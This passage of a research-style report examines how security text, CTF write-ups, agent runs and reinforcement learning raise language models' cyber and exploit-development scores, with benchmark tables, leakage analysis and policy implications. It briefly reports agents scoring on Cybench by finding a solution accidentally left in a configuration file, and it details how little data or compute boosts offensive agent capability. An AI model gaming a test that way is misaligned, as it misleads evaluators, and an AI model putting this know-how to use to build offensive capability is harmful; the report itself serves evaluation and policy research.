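| CTI-Bench, naming the type of weakness | 63.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| SECURE, known vulnerabilities | 75.1 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
| CTI-Bench, questions on threats | 68.8 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| MMLU, computer security | 83.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
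| CyberMetric | 92.0 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| SecBench | 82.8 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| SecEval | 75.6 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| SECURE, types of weakness | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| SECURE, attack techniques | 93.8 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| Average | 80.8 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 84.6 |

The curated text had less than a tenth as many tokens as the web text but raised the average about twice as much, so the amount of security text would have been a poor guide to its effect. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a small set of expert sources as textbook chapters, explanations and questions. Training on this rewritten text gave better results on nearly all their tests than training on about twice as much raw security text.

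The first two rows account for about 80% of RedSage's total gain. Foundation-Sec-8B also improved most at naming the type of weakness, by 9 points. In this test, the model reads a description of a published vulnerability and picks the right category from a standard catalogue. Public vulnerability records often contain both the description and the category, so the training material closely matches the test. Memorised answers can't explain all of the improvement. Ovadia and colleagues removed the test's records before training, and their 8-billion-parameter model still scored 74%, compared with 54% for the ordinary Qwen3 8B.

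Later training stages raised scores further. When Yu and colleagues trained the original Llama on worked reasoning examples from a stronger model, its score on the CISSP exam rose from 72.9% to 75.8%. Primus rose from 76.0% to 77.8% with the same examples. The team left CTI-Bench out of this comparison because the examples came from its questions. RedSage's instruction-trained version averaged 81.3% on the same nine tests, against 75.7% for Qwen3 8B, but its training included many general examples as well as 266,000 security conversations.

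### Knowledge without hands-on skill

All of these gains are on questions about security. None of the three projects reported results on CTF tasks, exploit development or a cyber range. Suryanto and colleagues wrote questions about offensive techniques, but the added text raised the base model's score on them only from 88.2% to 88.7%, even though the questions came from the training documents.

PrimeVul, which pairs a vulnerable function with its repaired version, is the closest to a practical test. Ovadia and colleagues ran the specialised models on it. A model has to judge both functions correctly, so random guessing would succeed on about 25% of pairs.

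| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, unmodified | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, unmodified | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| Primus 8B | 0.3% | 13.4% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| RedSage 8B | 1.6% | 14.8% |
| MiST 8B, before preference tuning | 14.0% | 18.0% |

Every model did worse than random guessing. A score near zero usually means that the model gave the same answer for both versions, as several small models did with the FreeBSD function in Fort's test. These models learned what kinds of weakness exist from billions of tokens of security text, but they still couldn't reliably tell whether a piece of code had one. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) likewise notes earlier evidence that language models know a lot about security but struggle to apply that knowledge in CTF tasks.

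Security text could still help a model learn more from later practice. When Ovadia and colleagues trained MiST and ordinary Qwen3 models on PrimeVul examples, MiST improved more at both 8 and 32 billion parameters. Security text might also help models learn from agent runs, but Ovadia and colleagues didn't test agents.

### What happened to general skills

General skills fell slightly after continued pretraining. Foundation-Sec-8B lost 2.4 points on the general knowledge test MMLU, and RedSage's base model lost an average of 1.6 points across six general tests. Primus became worse at following instructions. Even after some instruction training, its score on a conversation test was 7.91 out of 10, down from 8.35. Yu and colleagues recovered most of that loss by merging its parameters with the original model's, weighted three to one.

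RedSage and MiST scored higher than the ordinary Qwen3 8B on general tests, probably because their later training included a lot of general data. So a developer can add security text with almost no loss of other skills, and an outsider who looked only at general benchmarks would be unlikely to notice.

### Security text or a larger model

Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on roughly the same number of tokens, so its training used almost nine times the compute. Comparing both with Foundation-Sec-8B gives an idea of how the effect of adding security text compares with the effect of scale.

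| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench, questions on threats | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| CTI-Bench, naming the type of weakness | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| CyberMetric | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| SecBench | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% |
| Average | 70.9% | 73.8% | 78.4% |

On average, the larger model scored 7.5 points higher than the small one, and adding the text raised scores by 2.9 points, or 39% as much. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of model size, the text helped about as much as making the model 2.3 times larger (8.75 to the power of 0.39). That is a large gain for 0.03% more compute, but it was narrow. The text helped more than scale did at naming weaknesses but did nothing for the two broader tests, where scale added 7 and 10 points.

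A later version of Cisco's model, trained to reason before answering, fits the same pattern. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that it scored 75.3% at naming weaknesses, compared with 68.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, and that the two were level on the questions about threats.

The starting model mattered more than Cisco's security text. In the RedSage team's tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.4%, and Foundation-Sec-8B, which is the same model trained further on Cisco's text, averaged 76.9%. Qwen3 8B Base scored 80.8% with no added security text. Compute explains some of Qwen3's lead, since it trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama.

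Compute can't explain all the differences in models' scores. In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) tested models on questions from professional security exams. Larger open models generally did better, but Qwen3 14B came close to Llama 3.1 405B. If Qwen3 14B trained on 36 trillion tokens, it used about a twelfth of the compute. Keppler and colleagues credit better training methods and more careful data selection, but they didn't vary either one. On questions about configuring one manufacturer's equipment, the best model scored only 62.4%, below the typical pass mark of 80%. Scale may not help much with knowledge that is rare on the web.

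### When the answers are in the training data

Leakage is the presence of a test's answers, or close copies of them, in the training data. Security tests are especially prone to it because CTF and bug benchmarks mostly reuse old challenges and bugs. After a CTF competition, participants publish write-ups that explain each solution and often include the hidden string. When a company fixes a bug, the fix and a description usually become public too.

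A developer who adds security text may also add test answers without meaning to. RedSage's curated text, for example, includes 596 CTF write-ups with 11 million tokens. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that researchers now use the same competition archives for training and testing, and calls for standard ways to keep the two apart.

Models can also look up answers during a test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that this can happen even with tasks newer than the model. In one of its Cybench evaluations, agents found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Cutting off internet access prevents most look-ups but doesn't stop a model from using answers it has memorised.

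Researchers have several ways to detect or limit leakage:

- They can compare tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its data ends. *JavaVulBench* (2026) sorts its bugs this way separately for each model.
- They can ask for the answer without supplying the files needed to work it out. A model that produces the exact hidden string must have memorised it.
- They can rename or reword a task without changing its difficulty. A fall in the score suggests that the model relied on recognising the task.
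- They can search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. Ovadia and colleagues removed any sample that shared 13 consecutive words with one, and their checks together removed 3.78% of the data. This misses paraphrases.
- They can write private tasks, or mark test files with a unique "canary" string that developers can search for, a safeguard that *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes.

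Most of these methods estimate leakage across a whole benchmark. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that judging a single success requires reading the agent's run to see where the answer came from.

### How large the effect is

Lee and colleagues compared how well agents performed on old and new tasks. They entered agents in five live CTF competitions in 2025, whose tasks nobody had seen before, and ran the same agents on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses tasks from competitions held from 2017 to 2023. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two kinds of agent software. Each agent had three attempts per task and a budget of about $3 per attempt.

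The agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the new ones. Each of the three models did more than twice as well on the old tasks, and their ranking was the same on both sets. Leakage is a plausible cause, but the new tasks may have been harder. The competitions had broadly similar difficulty ratings, but Lee and colleagues call such ratings a coarse guide and describe their own evidence as suggestive.

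When two of the models were also told not to use any prior knowledge of the task, their success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, a loss of 14 solutions in 360 attempts. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving models only the description of each CTF task. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact hidden string for 2 of the 27 tasks (7.4%) from picoCTF, a popular student competition. No model did so for any of the NYU tasks. Opus 4.7 also got at least four consecutive characters right on 25.9% of the picoCTF tasks, but some of those could be lucky guesses, because the strings often spell words connected with the task.

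Benkraouda and colleagues then renamed or reworded tasks that three models had already solved. Success fell by at most 5 points on picoCTF and by 8 to 30 points on the NYU tasks, even though there was less recall on the NYU tasks. Some of the drop may be unrelated to memory, since an agent will sometimes fail a task it once solved even if nothing has changed.

Other studies found that leakage had little effect. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) had agents reproduce bugs in the Linux kernel and found that success did not depend on whether the bug was older than the training cutoff, although exploits for many of the older ones were public. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) examined code samples that seemed to have leaked and found that 84% of them contained nothing useful to memorise, for instance because the vulnerable function was missing. By contrast, the security company Endor Labs found that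 recall from training was the most common confirmed form of cheating when coding agents repaired vulnerabilities.

### Why leakage makes the data mix look more predictive

Suppose two models can each solve 16 of Cybench's 40 tasks by reasoning. The second model also trained on write-ups for six tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, and it remembers three of the answers, so it scores 47.5% while the first scores 40%. A researcher comparing their training data would find that the model with more exploit material scored 7.5 points higher. On new tasks of the same difficulty, both would score 40%.

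Checking a formula on models it wasn't fitted to won't reveal this error. If those models trained on the same write-ups and take the same test, the formula will predict their inflated scores quite well. The check needs new tasks as well as new models. GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench may partly reflect leakage, though the newer bugs may also be harder.

Leakage would also distort the results of a filtering study. Removing write-ups would lower the model's score on an old benchmark even if it could still attack new targets just as well, and the developer might conclude that filtering had made the model safer.

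Memorised exploits are still dangerous. Many organisations are slow to install updates, so an attacker can do real damage with a published exploit for an old bug. A model that can reproduce such an exploit is useful to an attacker, even if it couldn't have developed the exploit itself. A regulator would therefore need to test models on known and new vulnerabilities separately. The amount of exploit material in the training data may well predict capability on known vulnerabilities much better than capability on new ones.

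## Experiments that train on agent runs and practice tasks

Adding security text to the training data mainly improved models' answers to questions about security. Training on recordings of models working on security tasks has raised scores on CTF tasks, with far less data.

### What a run contains that a write-up leaves out

A write-up of a CTF task usually describes the route that worked. Two sentences might be enough for the earlier classroom puzzle, where the password is in the source of a web page. A model's run on the same puzzle would be much longer. The model might guess a password in the login form, get an error and search an empty folder before opening the page source. Another model that trains on this run learns to predict each command from the output before it, including the commands that follow a failure.

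Records of long attempts, including the failures, are much closer to what an agent has to do in a test. Long attacks depend heavily on recovering from failed steps, and write-ups contain few second tries. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) name the lack of such records as the main shortage in security training data. They work for a company that trains security models on this kind of data, so they have an interest in the claim, but it is plausible because people publish their solutions much more often than their dead ends.

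### Imitation and practice

Developers can train a model on agent runs in two ways. In imitation, they fine-tune it on recorded runs, often from a stronger model. This data is a fixed collection, so anyone who has it can count the tokens. In reinforcement learning, they supply tasks and a program that scores the model's attempts. These attempts become the training text, which changes as the model improves.

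*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) points out that training a model to imitate recorded runs doesn't prepare it for situations that the recorded model never got into. A weaker model makes more mistakes, so it will soon get into such situations. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own mistakes, which *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* concludes produces the largest gains of any training method. The survey also concludes that successes are rare in realistic environments, and a model that never succeeds has little to learn from.

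### Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo

The clearest evidence on imitation comes from two 2025 studies by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon. *Cyber-Zero* trained models on 9,464 simulated runs, in which language models wrote both the commands and the computer's replies. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* used only 486 runs, but these came from real attempts at 274 working CTF tasks.

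Both studies fine-tuned the same three Qwen3 models and tested them on the same 323 tasks: 91 high-school-level tasks from InterCode-CTF, 192 university-level tasks from NYU CTF Bench, and the 40 professional-level tasks in Cybench. The team kept tasks from these benchmarks out of the training runs. The table shows the share of the 323 tasks each model solved.

| Model | No added runs | CTF-Dojo, 486 runs | Cyber-Zero, 9,464 runs |
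|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The 8B model trained on the Cyber-Zero runs scored slightly higher than the 32B model that wasn't trained on them. If both had the same pretraining data, the 32B model took four times as much compute, so a forecast based only on compute would have ranked them in the wrong order. This is the strongest evidence so far that training data can matter more than compute for small models.

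About half of the 32B model's gain with CTF-Dojo came from the high-school tasks. On Cybench, the model solved seven of the 40 tasks, up from two. CTF tasks are also artificial, and *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) warns that training on them transfers poorly to real software.

Within each collection, more data gave better results. The scores of models trained on CTF-Dojo runs rose roughly in line with the number of runs. In the Cyber-Zero experiments, the 14B model trained on a tenth of the tasks scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below the 60.4% it scored before this training, while training on all the tasks raised its score to 73.6%. Going from one run per task to three also raised the 14B model's score on the university-level tasks from 5.7% to 9.9%.

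The number of runs in these two collections predicts very little about how much a model improves. CTF-Dojo had a twentieth as many runs as Cyber-Zero but gave the 32B model most of the improvement that Cyber-Zero did. Runs on real computers may improve a model more than simulated ones, or most of the benefit may come from the first few hundred runs of any kind. The two studies don't show which explanation is right, because the collections differ in both the number and kind of runs.

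### How small the added data is

Both studies discarded runs longer than 32,768 tokens, which gives an upper limit on the amount of data. Qwen3's pretraining used 36 trillion tokens.

Cyber-Zero: 9,464 × 32,768 ≈ 310 million tokens, or 0.0009% of pretraining

CTF-Dojo: 486 × 32,768 ≈ 16 million tokens, or 0.00004% of pretraining

Training made two passes over each collection, which doubles these percentages but leaves them tiny. Under the 6ND rule, compute rises by the same percentages.

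The 32B model's gain works out at 20.4 percentage points per thousand runs with CTF-Dojo and 1.2 with Cyber-Zero. The CTF-Dojo rate can't continue, because about 3,800 runs would then produce a perfect score. Such rates also depend on the test. The penetration-testing survey reports that 1,000 walkthroughs raised Qwen3 32B to 72.7% on AutoPenBench, another test of hacking skill. That was more than double its original score, so it gained at least 36 points per thousand walkthroughs.

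These amounts are so small that they are a serious problem for any rule based on percentages. If a regulator exempted models with less than 0.1% security data, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens could include nearly 36 billion tokens of it, over 100 times the Cyber-Zero collection and more than 2,000 times CTF-Dojo. Lowering the limit wouldn't help much, because an estimated 0.1% to 0.5% of ordinary web text already concerns security. For a model of this size, the difference between those two figures is hundreds of times larger than Cyber-Zero. Two developers could correctly declare the same share of security data to two decimal places even if only one had added the agent runs.

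A compute threshold would also miss them. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues found in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) that an attacker with eight hours on a single H100 chip could improve an agent's InterCode-CTF score by more than 40% relative to its starting point, without outside help. Even at the chip's full speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight hours of use comes to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or three millionths of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

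On the university-level tasks, training on the runs helped the 14B model more than a second attempt did. The Cyber-Zero version solved 7.7% with one attempt, while the original solved 3.0% with two. Sixteen million tokens can't contain much knowledge of security, so the runs probably teach a model to use what it already learned in pretraining. If so, the effect of a thousand runs depends heavily on which model is trained on them, and forecasts can't assume a fixed gain per run.

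The compute figure for a fine-tuned model also excludes the compute used for the model that produced the runs. Both collections relied on DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, which scored 30.3% on the same tests. The fine-tuned 32B models scored slightly higher, perhaps because they trained only on successful runs.

### When the data is a set of tasks

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B for about 250 rounds. In each round the model attempted four cryptography tasks eight times each, which comes to about 8,000 attempts over the whole run. Each attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens, so the model produced at most 66 million tokens, or 0.0004% of the number it was pretrained on.

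After training, the model solved 88% of tasks it hadn't practised in at least one of eight attempts, up from 35%. But these were new examples of the same types of puzzle as the practice tasks, and a program had generated both sets in the same way. A model can do very well on such a test by learning a limited set of methods.

Much of the early improvement was in how the model used its tools rather than in cryptography. At first the model often wrote working code but made up the output instead of running the code. The share of its code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly within the first 30 rounds. The share of attempts that solved the task rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%. Muzsai and colleagues also report improvements on picoCTF, where many tasks don't involve cryptography. That makes sense if the model mainly learned to use its tools properly.

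By 2026, practice of this kind had become part of training general-purpose models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on reproducing real bugs, the skill that CyberGym tests. OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-finding project, supplies tens of thousands of suitable cases, far more than exist for other security tasks. A data mix that counted only documents and tokens would omit them. The number and type of tasks and the number of attempts would describe this training better than a percentage of the data mix.

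### Do ordinary software runs have the same effect?

If agent runs mainly teach a model how to work as an agent, training on runs of ordinary software tasks should also raise cyber scores. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this in *CVE-Factory*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 32B either on runs in which a model repaired known vulnerabilities or on runs of general command-line tasks. They then tested each version on two vulnerability-repair benchmarks, LiveCVEBench and PatchEval, and on Terminal-Bench, which covers general command-line work.

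| Runs added to Qwen3 32B | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| 4,000 general runs | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% |
| 3,000 security runs | 31.1% | 19.8% | 31.3% |
| 4,000 security runs | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% |

On LiveCVEBench, training on the general runs produced a gain of 16.4 points, 54% of the 30.5-point gain from the same number of security runs. That is 4.1 points per thousand general runs and 7.6 per thousand security runs. On PatchEval, the general runs produced half the gain of the security runs. The security runs came from over 1,000 different tasks and the general runs from only 400, so some of the difference may be due to the variety of the tasks instead of their subject.

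Training on the security runs improved general command-line work at least as much as training on the general runs did, which suggests that the model learns many of the same habits from both. Before training, the model averaged 16 steps per task and submitted repairs without testing them. Afterwards it averaged 58 steps, explored the code and ran tests. It also got better at repairing programs in PHP and C, although the smaller security collection contained neither language.

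The Cyber-Zero study seems to contradict this. It tested two SWE-agent-LM models, which were fine-tuned on software engineering runs. The 7B model solved none of the CTF tasks, and the 32B model solved 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skill in debugging and writing code doesn't transfer to cybersecurity.

Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, about training on one kind of software task. When they examined the 7B model's attempts, they found that it failed to follow basic instructions, so it had probably overfitted to that kind of task. After training on the Cyber-Zero runs, the two models scored 16.7% and 26.3%, close to the 16.8% and 27.9% of ordinary Qwen2.5 models trained on the same runs. The earlier software training had given them no advantage, but it hadn't done much lasting harm either. A broader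 mix of ordinary tasks, like the one Luo and colleagues used, seems more likely to help.

Repairing a vulnerability is a defensive task, and nobody has published the same comparison for exploit development. If the result holds there too, a model could get about half the benefit of training on security runs from data that no one would label as security data. If a developer left cyber tasks out of training, as Anthropic has chosen to do, its models would still get that benefit unless it also gave up general agent training, which would make them much less useful.

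### OpenAI's worst-case test

The main counterexample to these large gains is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous someone else could make its open-weight model gpt-oss with further training. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, on 264 CTF tasks and tested it on harder, professional ones.

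The extra training seemed to raise the score slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. The model solved none of the five small cyber ranges without hints, before or after the training. It still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model from a few months earlier. The team also tried imitating successful runs and choosing among several attempts in different ways, but none added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group judged the specially trained model to be below its "High" level of cyber capability.

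Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, wasted effort on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more cyber practice added little, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as a general agent. This supports the view that cyber capability depends mostly on general capability.

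But 264 tasks is a small set, and the team acknowledges that it covered some skills poorly and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also had an interest in a result that would let it release the model, although it used its own best training methods and assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. The result is a good estimate of what that training could do for that model, but it doesn't set a limit on what cyber training can do in general.

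### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

The gpt-oss result suggests that stronger models might gain less from cyber training, but the other experiments don't show such a simple pattern. Qwen3 32B gained about 10 points from training on 486 agent runs, while gpt-oss, a stronger model, gained almost nothing from 264 practice tasks. If stronger models do gain less, a regulator could worry less about cyber training as general models improve.

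In the two Amazon studies, the largest Qwen3 model gained the most. Lbath and colleagues tested whether this pattern held across a wider range of starting scores. They planted 1,034 vulnerabilities in real software projects, recorded how GPT-5.4-mini repaired them, and trained three of Google's Gemma 4 models on the successful runs. The table gives the share of vulnerabilities repaired in two tests.

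| Model | SEC-bench, before | SEC-bench, after | PatchEval, before | PatchEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.0% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% | 16.7% | 3.9% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 72.7% | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 74.0% | | 13.0% | |

On SEC-bench, which closely resembles the training tasks, stronger models gained more, with gains ranging from 3.3 to 14.7 points. But on PatchEval, which uses other programming languages, the strongest model gained the least. It was already almost as good as GPT-5.4-mini on that benchmark, so it had less to learn from GPT-5.4-mini's runs. Training also helped without a better model to learn from. The 31B model's SEC-bench score rose from 58.0% to 64.7% when it trained on its own successful runs.

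The strongest evidence against shrinking gains comes from a much larger model. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, mainly on runs that reproduced or repaired real bugs. The model's score on CyberGym rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, with an hour per task. Two larger open models without this training, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, scored 43.3% and 51.7%.

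The fine-tuned model showed its new habits in the test. It built programs with a memory-error detector 1,795 times, compared with 155 times before fine-tuning. It also guessed less often, submitting five or more answers in 2.0% of runs, down from 10.4%.

Some of the 28.5-point gain may not carry over to other tests. CyberGym measures the same task the model was trained on, and both the benchmark and the training data draw on bugs from OSS-Fuzz, so any overlap between them would inflate the score. The score also depended on the software surrounding the model. The same fine-tuned model scored only 45.6% when that software cut off the older part of long runs. OpenAI, by contrast, trained on easier tasks and tested on harder ones, which makes a large gain less likely.

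A model seems to gain a lot when the runs show a way of working that it is capable of but rarely uses, and little when it already works that way or something else limits it. Its general strength doesn't determine how much it gains. Qwen 3.5 was strong but hardly ever checked its work in the way the runs demonstrated. gpt-oss had already practised a lot as an agent, and more CTF tasks didn't fix its remaining faults.

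There is little evidence from the strongest models. On ExploitGym, OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber scored six points higher than the general GPT-6 Astra. This gain is larger than it looks if only about 65% of the tasks are solvable, because it then closes more than a quarter of the gap between Astra's score and the highest possible score. The two models may differ in ways other than their cyber training. Astra's training may also have included practice on many security tasks, in which case the comparison would show only the effect of adding more.

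## Released models whose makers withheld cyber training

Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the training of some of its 2026 models, whereas OpenAI specialised GPT-6 Cyber for security work. Anthropic's omission is the closest thing to a data ablation at the frontier, where outside researchers can't afford to train models with and without such data and compare them. Its effect is hard to isolate because Anthropic also changed many other things between models and published little about them.

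### What Anthropic said about each model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the model's system card, a report on its tests and risks, Anthropic (2026) said the model scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. The company said it hadn't trained the model specifically to hack, and that its hacking skills came from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy.

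Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public soon afterwards and said that it had tried to selectively reduce the model's cyber skills during training. It is hard to tell how well that worked, because Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym but also stopped its attempts much sooner. The two facts may be connected, since training a model away from hacking could easily make it abandon exploits early. Opus 4.7 still kept much of the skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports a CyberGym score of 73.1% for Opus 4.7, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the company's cheaper line.

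Opus 4.8 came out in May. The section on cyber tests in its card does not mention cyber training, but Quartz (2026) later reported that Anthropic had withheld such training from both Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cyber skill probably came from general improvements. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 repeats this almost word for word.

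There is less information about the strongest models. Anthropic introduced the cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5, from June, without stating whether the model had cyber training, and did the same in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came three weeks later, does not mention withheld cyber training, although the summary for Opus 5 did.

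### The scores

Anthropic's cards combine public benchmarks with two of the company's own tests. One takes its name and targets from the OSS-Fuzz project. The model gets about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no hints about particular flaws, and has to find a flaw and exploit it. Causing a memory error earns 0.2, and taking control of the program's execution earns the full 1.0.

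The other test uses flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla has since fixed. The model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and must turn one into a working exploit. It targets Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer layers of defence, and makes 250 attempts in all.

The table gives results with Anthropic's misuse filters switched off. A blank means that the cards give no comparable figure.

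| Model | ExploitBench, average achievements out of 16 | ExploitBench, runs with code execution, out of 410 | OSS-Fuzz, targets with any crash | OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | Firefox, working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.07 | 0 | 31.6% | 0 | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.66 | | | 0 | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 | 61.5% or 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 | 54.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
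| Mythos Preview | 9.90 | | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.61 | 222 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

Anthropic has published two incompatible figures for the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which Opus 4.8 produced a crash: 38.5% in the system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and 61.5% in those for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The two numbers add up to 100, so someone probably swapped the successes and the failures. The higher figure is more plausible, because Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 on this test, and the lower figure would put Opus 4.8 well behind it. The discrepancy affects the argument about training, because the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is 41 points if the lower figure is right and only 18 if the higher one is.

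### Finding flaws without being trained to

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but clearly worse at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that the company describes this gap as a deliberate result of how it trained the model. This explanation is plausible because a model should get better at finding vulnerabilities as it gets better at programming, while developing exploits might require separate training.

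One way to check this is to measure how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the newer Opus 5 closed on each test. On Firefox, Opus 4.8 scored 8.8%, Opus 5 scored 52.4% and Mythos 5 scored 88.4%, so Opus 5 closed 55% of the gap. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, the scores were 24.4%, 33.7% and 47.0% in the same order, so Opus 5 closed 41% of the gap.

| Measure | Share of the distance that Opus 5 covered |
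|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any crash | 97% |
| ExploitBench, average achievements | 87% |
| ExploitBench, runs with code execution | 75% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 31% |

The order is what we would expect from Anthropic's interpretation, and the first figure hardly changes if the lower score for Opus 4.8 is correct. But exploitation lags only relative to Mythos 5, and it improved greatly over Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, code execution rose from 2 runs to 99, and on Firefox, working exploits rose from 22 to 131. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, a model learned to build browser exploits about half the time without any targeted cyber practice.

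The apparent equality in discovery may also be an artefact of the test. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 all crashed between 76% and 80% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 even though it was much better at exploitation. The strongest models seem to have run out of targets they can crash, in which case the test wouldn't show a real difference in discovery between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

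The full exploit counts on OSS-Fuzz, 4 and 13, are small. If each of the 17 exploits were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The gap is probably real, but this test alone is weak evidence for it.

The Firefox test gives better evidence because many more attempts succeeded. Anthropic awards half marks for gaining control of a processor register, a step towards a working exploit, and describes Opus 5's high rate of partial success as skill in finding vulnerabilities. That description is odd because the model starts from crashes that another model found. The partial scores are more useful for showing the stage at which each model fails. Opus 4.8 completed the exploit in 13% of the attempts in which it gained at least register control, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 98% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 therefore did have a specific weakness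 in the last stage of building an exploit, although it was far better at that stage than Opus 4.8.

On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task. With six hours, Mythos 5 pulled further ahead, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5*. A model that simply lacked a technique would probably fall behind at both time limits, so part of Opus 5's weakness may be that it uses long attempts less effectively.

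Sonnet 5 crashed many more OSS-Fuzz targets than Sonnet 4.6 and got slightly further on ExploitBench and Firefox. But its CyberGym score fell from 65.2% to 52.7%, and the share of tasks in which it caused any crash fell from 79.3% to 65.4%. In CyberGym the model gets a description of the bug, so the tasks ought to be easier than finding bugs unaided. Perhaps Sonnet 4.6 had practised on similar tasks and Sonnet 5 hadn't. If so, the drop would be the clearest sign in the cards that withholding training lowered a score. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, and a change in how persistently the model works could also have caused it.

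### The missing comparison group

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 would be a natural experiment only if one model received cyber training and the other didn't. Anthropic has described the training of Opus 5 but not that of Mythos 5, so nobody outside the company knows whether their cyber training differs.

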